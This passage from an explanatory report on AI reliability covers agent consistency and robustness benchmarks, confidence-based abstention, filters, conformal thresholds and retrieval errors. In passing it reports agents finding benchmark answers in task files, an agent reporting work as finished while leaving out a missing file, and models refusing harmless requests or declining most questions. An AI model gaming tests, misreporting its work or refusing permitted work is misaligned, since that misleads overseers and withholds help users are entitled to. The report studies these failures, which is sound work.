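- A program made 20% of the agent's calls to tools and other software run into faults such as timeouts and server errors.
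- Another program changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A program checked whether the agent had succeeded, and GPT-4o judged whether it had broken rules, for instance by refunding the wrong amount.

*Outcome consistency* measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's score is

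$$(2p - 1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent would therefore score 0.84 if one attempt in five went differently on a quarter of the tasks and it was perfectly consistent on the rest. With only five attempts, the measure is somewhat generous. A task that really succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

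The following figures come from *Benchmark*, Princeton's results page for GAIA. The rows on rewording, faults and formats show how much of its original accuracy an agent kept.

| Measure on GAIA | Lowest of 15 | Highest of 15 | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 66% | 100% | 88% |
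| Accuracy kept with faults | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy kept with changed formats | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The most and least accurate agents had the same outcome consistency, 0.84, because an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. Among capable agents, inconsistency affects how an operator can deal with errors. If the invented service's model gets the same 10 of 50 rare questions wrong every time, the operator can find those questions with one test and route them to a person. If each of the 50 questions instead fails one time in five, one test still finds about 10 errors but misses about 40 other questions that can go wrong.

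Agents were usually more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order. Cost and running time also varied considerably between attempts, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's consistency score, which covers outcomes, actions and costs, was 0.84 on τ-bench's structured airline tasks but only 0.61 on GAIA.

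Rewording requests hurt most agents more than technical faults did. The agent with the highest overall reliability score on GAIA kept 77% of its accuracy after rewording, falling from 68.5% to about 53%. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading a request does less harm there because only a few actions are possible, whereas on GAIA it can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

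Some of the measured effect may come from rewordings that changed how hard the tasks were. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version names Paris, which makes the task easier. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder by leaving out a detail. The researchers also capped the share of accuracy kept after rewording at 100%, so chance could lower an agent's score but not raise it above 100%.

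The good results with faults are less reassuring because few faults would reach the agent. In the published code outline, the testing program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their faults and format changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice.

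Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA had an AUROC of only 0.57, so its confidence gave little indication of which answers were wrong. Discrimination is often weak even on τ-bench, where GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% and an AUROC of 0.567, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Weak discrimination limits how much an operator gains by withholding low-confidence answers.

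Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations, and serious violations were rare. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (which combines calibration and discrimination), and they designed it so that greater accuracy does not automatically raise it. On GAIA, an agent with an accuracy of 25.7% scored 0.82 and the most accurate agent scored 0.84, so the overall score is a poor basis for choosing between them. The number of errors can also fall steeply while this score rises slowly.

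Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The final results correct an earlier formula that gave a consistency of zero to every task where the five attempts did not all agree, which made the consistency range of 30% to 75% in older summaries too low. Some agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in a task file or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark, and the researchers blocked these routes for the final results.

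The study's two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents perform. It used 26 tasks on τ-bench, so each task is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers used only one agent set-up per benchmark, and results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the set-up can matter. Using a temperature of zero may also have made agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The study does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

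In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan considered whether high enough accuracy could make these measures irrelevant. They thought this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that act on their own in high-stakes work, and doubted that agents were on track to reach it. The invented service's target of 99.99% lies within that range.

### The same question on different days

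Ordinary users also get different answers to the same question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

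Daily questioning is closer to what users experience than five attempts in a laboratory, but it is harder to tell why an answer changed. The cause may be randomness, a model update or different web search results. The user faces the same risk in each case. The results from 22 questions are more useful for identifying kinds of error than for measuring how common they are.

### Stress-testing a model on one's own task

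Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines repeated attempts, reworded tasks and injected faults, and varies the strength of the last two. An operator can do something similar with a few hundred real questions whose answers are known:

1. Ask every question several times without changing anything. This shows how often answers switch between right and wrong by chance.
2. Reword the questions, preferably in the way real users write. Someone who knows the field should confirm that the right answer is still the same and that the new wording neither gives it away nor omits anything.
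3. Change the format but not the content, for example the order of the fields, the style of the dates or the type of file.
4. Remove a piece of information that the answer depends on, such as the patient's weight from a question about a dose. The model should now ask for the weight or decline, and any specific dose counts as an error. It is also worth adding an irrelevant detail, like the small kiwis.
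5. Compare each question's result before and after the change.

The last step, pairing the results, makes small effects visible. Suppose the invented service tests 500 rare questions, gets 100 wrong, and then tests reworded versions of the same questions.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 370 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 90 |

The error rate rises from 20% to 24%. Let *b* be the 30 questions that went from right to wrong, *c* the 10 that went from wrong to right, and *n* the 500 questions. The change and its approximate 95% margin are

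$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 4.0 \pm 2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The true increase is therefore probably between 1.5 and 6.5 points. If the tester had used two separate sets of 500 questions, the margin of error would have been about 5.1 points, and the same increase could easily have been due to chance.

Some of the 40 switches would have happened without any rewording. If repeating the questions unchanged turns 12 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, chance explains many of the switches but not the net loss of 20 right answers. Rewordings of the same question tend to fail together, so the tester should average the results for each question before comparing questions, instead of counting each rewording as a separate question.

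The tester should also read the 30 questions the model got wrong, because they may share a cause the operator can fix, such as an abbreviation the model misreads. Since accuracy can fall abruptly, it helps to start with mild changes and make them stronger until the error rate exceeds what the task allows. The operator then knows roughly which inputs to send to a person.

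## Getting a model to decline when it does not know

The hypothetical service would give fewer wrong answers if its model declined the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Post-trained models often guess instead, partly because the tests developers rely on reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *q* of being right expects *q* points from guessing and none from declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing.

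Developers compare models and training methods by their accuracy scores, so a change that prevents errors can make a model look worse. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions from the benchmark SimpleQA twice, and withheld the answer if the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, but its accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly, also fell from 49% to 42%.

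### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for wrong answers and telling the model the price. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, answering pays when

$$q - (1-q)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. To set this threshold at *t*, the tester uses a penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

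| Confidence target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Their 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, when it should be 3. If every answer had to meet the hypothetical service's limit of 1 error in 10,000, the penalty would be 9,999.

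Models only partly follow such rules. The four models declined more often as the target rose, but at the 75% and 90% targets (penalties of 3 and 9) they all scored below zero, the score for declining every question. This means the share of their answers that were right fell short of both targets. Other models decline too often. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a target of only 10%.

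Models often respond less than they should to the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose as much as 100 points for a wrong answer, and this only partly changed how often the models abstained. In *I-CALM*, Zong and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding "I don't know" had much more effect than penalizing errors. One of their prompts gave 0.4 points for "I don't know" and deducted 1 point for an error, so answering had the higher expected score only above 70% confidence.

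The wording of an instruction can affect how often a model abstains more than the confidence target it sets. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. With a target of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Abstention in eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, changed by at most 5 points. Frequent refusals after adding such a line therefore don't show that the model is weighing its chance of being right.

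### Training a model to follow a target

An earlier attempt to train one model for many confidence targets failed because how often the model declined to answer hardly changed with the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to a step in the training algorithm. The model responds to each question several times, and the algorithm takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for that group of responses, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

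Suppose half of the responses are wrong and half are abstentions. At a target of 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, and at 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After the division, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the training signal no longer reflects that the penalty for an error is nine times as large at 0.9. He and colleagues drop the division. They also multiply all rewards at a given target by (1 − *t*)ᵇ, with *b* rising from 0 to 1 during training, so that the largest penalties don't make training unstable. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected reward.

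When the accuracy target was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The target gave real control over how often the model abstained, but its answers still fell short of 90% accuracy.

Performance was still weakest on rare facts. When forced to answer, the larger model got 8% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified right. Across ten accuracy targets, its answers fell short by an average of 37 percentage points, about as much as if it had answered every question. It declined many questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more likely to be right. On AA-Omniscience questions, the average shortfall was 21 points, compared with 28 if it had never declined.

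### Signals for an outside filter

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate program to withhold low-confidence answers. The program needs a measure of confidence for each answer.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave to each token of its answer | Their average |
| Stated confidence | A request for a number | A number, usually from 0 to 100 |
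| Self-assessment, or P(True) | The question, the answer and a request to judge it | The probability of "True" rather than "False" |
| Agreement | Several answers to the same question | How widely their meanings vary |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model as it answers | An estimate from a separately trained classifier |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | The question alone | How far it lies from familiar questions |

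*Token probabilities* require no extra computation if the model's interface provides them. They are usually averaged with the geometric mean, so tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or 0.71. Post-training makes this signal much less useful. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training multiplied the number of errors made with at least 95% confidence by 10 to 35. The error rate among all answers with at least that confidence rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the post-trained versions.

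These confident errors were most common for lesser-known subjects, whose Wikipedia articles get 10 to 10,000 views a month. The chat format explains part of the increase. But three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when Huang and colleagues gave both the same plain prompts. Training on human preferences seems to contribute, because it keeps widening the lead of the favoured answer. Limiting that lead cut Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard preference training.

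*Stated confidence* can be used with any model, but small models often give nearly the same number every time. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. About 68% of its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%, though the strict answer matching probably counted some right answers as wrong. Three other small models had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52.

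Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and readability. It separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55, so these features gave users little help in spotting errors. Larger recent models state more realistic confidence levels, but the Princeton results on GAIA show that these levels may still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

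Training can improve a model's self-assessment. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original's answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, training the judge raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another question set, the trained judge still did worse than declining every question would have.

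*Agreement* rests on the idea that a model without the answer will guess differently each time. Semantic entropy, a measure from Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024), groups answers that mean the same and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where *p_c* is the share of answers in group *c*. Ten identical answers give 0, and a split of six, three and one gives 0.90. The measure fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, 68% of the confident errors came back unchanged in repeated attempts. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones.

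Pandey and colleagues had better results with Apple's model. Sampling five answers per question gave an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia. Declining whenever the answers disagreed cut confident inventions from 75% to 3% and raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 43% to 83%. This required extra computation and lost some answers, which may explain much of the contrast with Huang and colleagues, who looked for defences that kept at least 97% of the right answers. The five they tried, including repeated sampling, removed at most 8% of the confident errors.

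*Internal activations* are available only to someone who can run the model's weights. They often carry information about errors that the answer does not show, but Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that classifiers trained to detect errors on one kind of task often failed on others. Huang and colleagues tracked which next word Mistral-7B favoured at each layer. The favoured word settled only in the last 15% of the layers for both confident right answers and confident errors, so this method gave no early warning. A trained classifier may still find other signs of errors in the activations, since this method looks only at the favoured word.

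Unfamiliar-input detectors can stop a question before the model answers. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system compares a new prompt with its nearest neighbours among about 40,000 ordinary requests and scores it from 0 to 1. On two collections of offensive posts, it caught 95% while wrongly flagging 2.0% and 3.5% of harmless prompts.

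However, they tested it on harmful text, which is a different problem from rare facts. A measure of distance would probably let through a question about an obscure official's birthday, because it lies close to thousands of other birthday questions. Surprising words are another possible warning sign, but Mi and colleagues tested that approach on figurative language, not rare facts. To catch rare subjects, an operator could instead extract the names from each question and count how often they appear in a public corpus.

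### Risk against coverage

To compare strict and lenient thresholds for a filter, a tester ranks the answers by confidence, releases those above each threshold, and records the coverage and the *risk*, which is the error rate among the released answers. Plotting these results gives a curve of risk against coverage. With a useful confidence signal, risk falls as coverage shrinks. If the signal has an AUROC of 0.5, declining more questions generally leaves risk unchanged.

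Confident errors limit how much a model can lower its error rate by declining to answer when its confidence is low. Post-trained Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Huang and colleagues tested, got 62% of all questions wrong. If it gave only answers with at least 95% confidence, it would answer 31% of the questions and still get 26% of those wrong.

To choose a threshold, the operator needs questions with known answers, though perhaps not many. For one model in Moon's tests, a threshold fitted to 100 such questions did worse than declining everything, and one fitted to 200 did better. The questions must resemble those the service receives. When Moon fitted thresholds on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the models answered 29% of the questions at a target of 0.75 but got fewer than 75% of those right. Thresholds fitted on PopQA were too cautious when applied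 to TriviaQA. This suggests fitting the threshold on the rarest questions the service receives.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods choose the threshold so that it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The operator takes *n* questions with known answers and counts, for each threshold, the number *k* that would lead to a released wrong answer. The operator then uses the most lenient threshold for which

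$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The probability of releasing a wrong answer to the next question is then at most *α*. With 999 questions and an *α* of 1%, *k* can be at most 9.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the old questions and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. It compares the operator's threshold with the most lenient one that would release wrong answers to at most a share *α* of all *n* + 1 questions. The operator's threshold is at least as strict, because the "+1" already counts the new answer as wrong. The new question is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so the lenient threshold would release a wrong answer to it with probability at most *α*, and the operator's threshold can't raise that probability.

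Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If new customers ask about rarer subjects than earlier customers did, the two sets of questions are no longer interchangeable, and the guarantee fails without any visible sign. The thresholds in the studies by Moon and by Terven and colleagues were not conformal, but their failures on a second question set show how large the effect of a shift can be.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of released answers, as Terven and colleagues point out. It also averages over common and rare questions. An *α* of 1% would allow the invented service 10 released errors among its 1,000 daily questions, and all 10 could be on the 50 rare ones. The operator can calibrate on rare questions alone, but an *α* of 1 in 10,000 then requires at least 9,999 rare questions with known answers and no released errors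 among them.

### Missing information

Some questions cannot be answered, such as one that asks for a dose without giving the patient's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many with missing details, false premises or unknown answers. Further training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact but also make it more likely to answer an unanswerable question. The models tested are older than today's, so the 24% may no longer hold.

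An agent may also fail to mention that a file or something else it needed was missing. If its report looks finished, the user has no reason to suspect this. Operators can prevent some of these cases by using an ordinary program to check that every required file and field is present before the model starts.

### A filter for the rare questions

Suppose the invented service adds a filter that stops 7 of the 10 wrong answers to rare questions each day and 4 of the 40 right ones.

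| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Deferred to a person | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The error rate among released answers falls from 20% to 7.7% (3 of 39). Including the 9.5 errors on common questions, the service's daily errors fall from 19.5 to 12.5, and 12.5 is still 125 times its limit.

This filter is better than many real ones. It catches 70% of the wrong answers and passes 90% of the right ones, so its AUROC is (0.7 + 0.9)/2, or 0.80. That matches the highest score among Princeton's 15 agents on GAIA and exceeds the 0.75 from repeated answers on Apple's model. A filter that deferred 11 questions at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 and stop only about 2 of the 10 errors.

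Deferring a question also has a cost, since a person has to answer it and the user has to wait. At $1,000 per error, stopping 7 errors saves $7,000 a day. If the person always answers correctly, the filter is worth using as long as each of the 11 deferrals costs less than about $640. If the filter had the same success rates on the 950 common questions, it would stop about 7 wrong answers and 94 right ones, and would be worth using only if each deferral cost less than about $66.

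Many systems decline far too often. Apple's model refused 18% of 310 harmless requests for summaries, yet it invented answers to 69% of questions with false premises. In Moon's tests, the line offering "I abstain" led one model to decline 483 of 500 questions at a target of 0.5, although it would have answered about 155 of them correctly. Such a system would look excellent if an operator counted only the errors a filter stops, so the operator should also count the correct answers it withholds, separately for rare and common questions.

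## How far retrieval reduces errors

Retrieval gives a model documents that may contain the answer, whether the fact was missing from its training data or the model fails to recall it.

Mallen and colleagues, whose 2023 study linked accuracy to Wikipedia page views, found that retrieval helped most on unpopular subjects. It could cause errors on popular ones, because a misleading passage sometimes displaced a correct answer the model would have given without it. They suggested retrieving documents only for less popular subjects.

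### From question to citation

A typical system writes a search query, searches the web or a document collection, ranks the results, reads some of them, and answers with citations. Many assistants first decide whether to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five older or smaller commercial models on questions about news from after their training. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 questions, but answered 38 of those 39 correctly. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90%, but did worse when a question had no time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". A question about an obscure official's birthday also lacks such a cue.

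Chatbots can get even major news wrong. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test by *Wired* in which some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

A model has to know a little about a subject to write a good search query. Jackson and colleagues give the example of MCP, short for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that thinks MCP means "Multi Client Persistence" and searches for that will find nothing useful. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a search tool raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B on French trivia from 47% to 79%, but that of Llama-3.1-8B only from 51% to 63%. Qwen may have gained more because it writes better queries.

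Retrieval cannot help when no relevant document exists or the collection does not include one. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) sorts 1,200 failures of a system that uses Wikipedia to answer questions about pictures. In 26% of the failures, the collection had nothing on the subject, and in another 12%, it had relevant material but the search missed it. Accuracy was 74% for subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month and 41% for those with fewer than 100. The paper's text still contains replies to its reviewers, so these figures deserve some caution.

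Some search programs also handle rare names badly. Many of them compare embeddings, which represent a text's meaning, instead of matching words. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), such programs do far worse than keyword search on simple questions about named things, and work mainly for common names that appeared in their training data. A service whose users ask about obscure drugs or statutes should probably also run a keyword search.

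A search can rank a document with a similar name first. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked a legal research tool for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. Passing more results to the model makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that answers were best with a moderate number of passages and got worse with more.

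Models often don't open the pages they find. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested seven model set-ups on facts that had changed since training, such as which club a footballer plays for. When a model answered from the short extracts in the search results, 6.4% of its answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Models may skip pages more often on some kinds of question, which could explain part of this difference. But giving a model the page directly also helped. On 50 sports claims, Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the page was in its prompt.

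A model can also give an outdated answer when the current page is in its prompt, as Qwen3-8B did when it endorsed 8 of 49 outdated sports claims. Walters and colleagues examined the model's internal activity in a related test, in which one line of the prompt gave a player's old club and an attached page gave the new one. When Qwen3-8B failed, its internal activity favored the new club in some of the upper layers, then the old club in the last few. Repeating the full prompt after each opened page is easy to try, and it corrected 41 of 157 failures in another test.

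Even stronger models make errors when sources conflict. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) analysed the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about fast-changing facts. They checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, then had the model answer again, first with only the correct documents and then with the other results added. The main problem was that models answered correctly from the right documents alone but made errors when conflicting ones were present. Choosing the newest page doesn't settle such conflicts, because it may answer a slightly different question or be old text that an unreliable site republished under a new date.

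Finally, the citation may not support the answer. When Walters and colleagues asked for an answer with a source and the answer was out of date, the cited page contradicted it for 27 of 33 citations, so a user who clicked on the link would usually have noticed the mistake. Sometimes the cited page is out of date too. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It cited an outdated article on PayPal's own site and had opened none of its 18 search results.

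### Errors when the search succeeds and when it fails

Let *s* be the share of questions for which the system finds a document containing the answer. The overall error rate is then

$$\text{error} = s \times e_{\text{found}} + (1-s) \times e_{\text{missed}}$$

where *e*_found and *e*_missed are the error rates on the questions where the search succeeded and failed.

Suppose the invented service adds retrieval for its 50 rare questions a day. It finds the right document for 80% of them and gets 4% of those wrong. It gets 25% of the others wrong, more than the original 20%, because the questions it misses tend to be the most obscure and irrelevant documents can mislead the model. The error rate is

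$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 3.2\% + 5.0\% = 8.2\%$$

This gives 4.1 errors a day instead of 10. The missed questions are a fifth of the total but account for 2.5 of the 4.1 errors, so they offer more room for improvement.

| Change to the service | Error rate on rare questions | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 4.1 |
| Half as many errors when the document is found | 6.6% | 3.3 |
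| Search succeeds for 90% instead of 80% | 6.1% | 3.1 |
| Half as many errors when the document is missed | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Search always succeeds | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| Model declines whenever the search fails | 3.2% | 1.6 |

Declining to answer produces fewer errors than a perfect search here because it also avoids errors on the 10 hardest questions, which go unanswered or to a person. But the system has to detect that its search has failed, and it may miss this when the search returns a document about someone or something with a similar name.

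Including the 9.5 errors on common questions, the service still makes 13.6 errors a day, or 136 times its limit. Using retrieval on the common questions too could add errors. If misleading passages raised the error rate on those questions from 1% to just over 1.6%, the extra errors would cancel the entire reduction on rare questions.

In other systems, most of the errors come from questions where the search succeeded. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) tests question answering over intelligence reports. A keyword search placed the source document among the first ten results for about 97% of the questions. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the models tested as readers, still gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions and 70% of questions about risks when it was given the correct text, so better search could hardly reduce these errors. Current error rates are probably lower, because Llama-3.3-70B is an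 old model and flawed answers are not always wrong.

More capable models tend to make fewer mistakes in reading retrieved documents, so a larger share of the remaining errors comes from the search. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of questions about document collections, found that failure to find the right document became the largest source of errors as models improved. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for fast-changing facts on the web, probably because the web contains both old and new versions of the same fact. Operators should therefore expect more errors from missed documents if they use a stable, well-edited collection, and more from conflicting documents if they rely on the open web.

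A retrieved passage can be about the right subject and still lack the needed fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports this at 27.3% of the steps in questions that needed several facts. Reordering the search results raised accuracy by 25.3% where the search had missed the passage, but made practically no difference where the passage was there without the fact. A tester who counts such passages as found will overestimate *s* and attribute errors to the model that come from gaps in the collection.

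### The same questions with and without search

Several studies have asked recent models the same questions with and without search. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and required citations in the first three fields. OpenAI measured false claims in the GPT-5 family's answers to open-ended factual requests, including requests for biographies. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

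| Study and model | What counts as a failure | Without search | With search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | No correct answer | 51.4% | 29.9% | 42% |
| Hu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No correct answer | 66.0% | 35.4% | 46% |
| Hu and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B | No correct answer | 84.7% | 82.6% | 2% |
| Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Hallucination | 60.0% | 30.2% | 50% |
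| Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Hallucination | 53.8% | 38.2% | 29% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 with reasoning, biographies | False claim | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |

The invented service's reduction, from 20% to 8.2%, is 59%. That is within the range of these results but better than most of them.

OpenAI's failure rates are not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues. OpenAI's requests concern well-documented topics, whereas Hu and colleagues took many of their questions from SealQA, whose makers revised each question until leading models consistently failed. Hu and colleagues also count abstentions as failures. Their percentages imply that they used only 144 questions, so chance alone could move each rate by 7 or 8 points.

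In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's results, GPT-5 mini without search answered 37% of the news questions correctly, got about 14% wrong, and declined to answer about half. With search, it answered 83% correctly and got about 3% wrong. The questions suited search well because they were multiple-choice and asked for single facts from news articles.

Fan and colleagues found smaller gains partly because they also checked the sources. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited work did not exist or did not support it, even if the claim was true. On questions about research papers, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, the share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could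 not open from the links they found.

In two cases, search did not lower the hallucination rate. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The grading is also imperfect, since the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

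Results depend on the search tool as well as the model. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with outside search tools than with OpenAI's built-in one. None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Legal research tools

Legal research looks ideal for retrieval because publishers maintain large, authoritative collections of cases and statutes. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant US providers, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", a claim quoted in *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, the preprint of the study by Magesh and colleagues.

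In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their 202 questions before running them so that they could not choose questions based on the results.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam |
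| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels counts as theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

Legal experts graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked sources for their key statements. Another grader independently graded 48 answers and assigned the same category 85% of the time.

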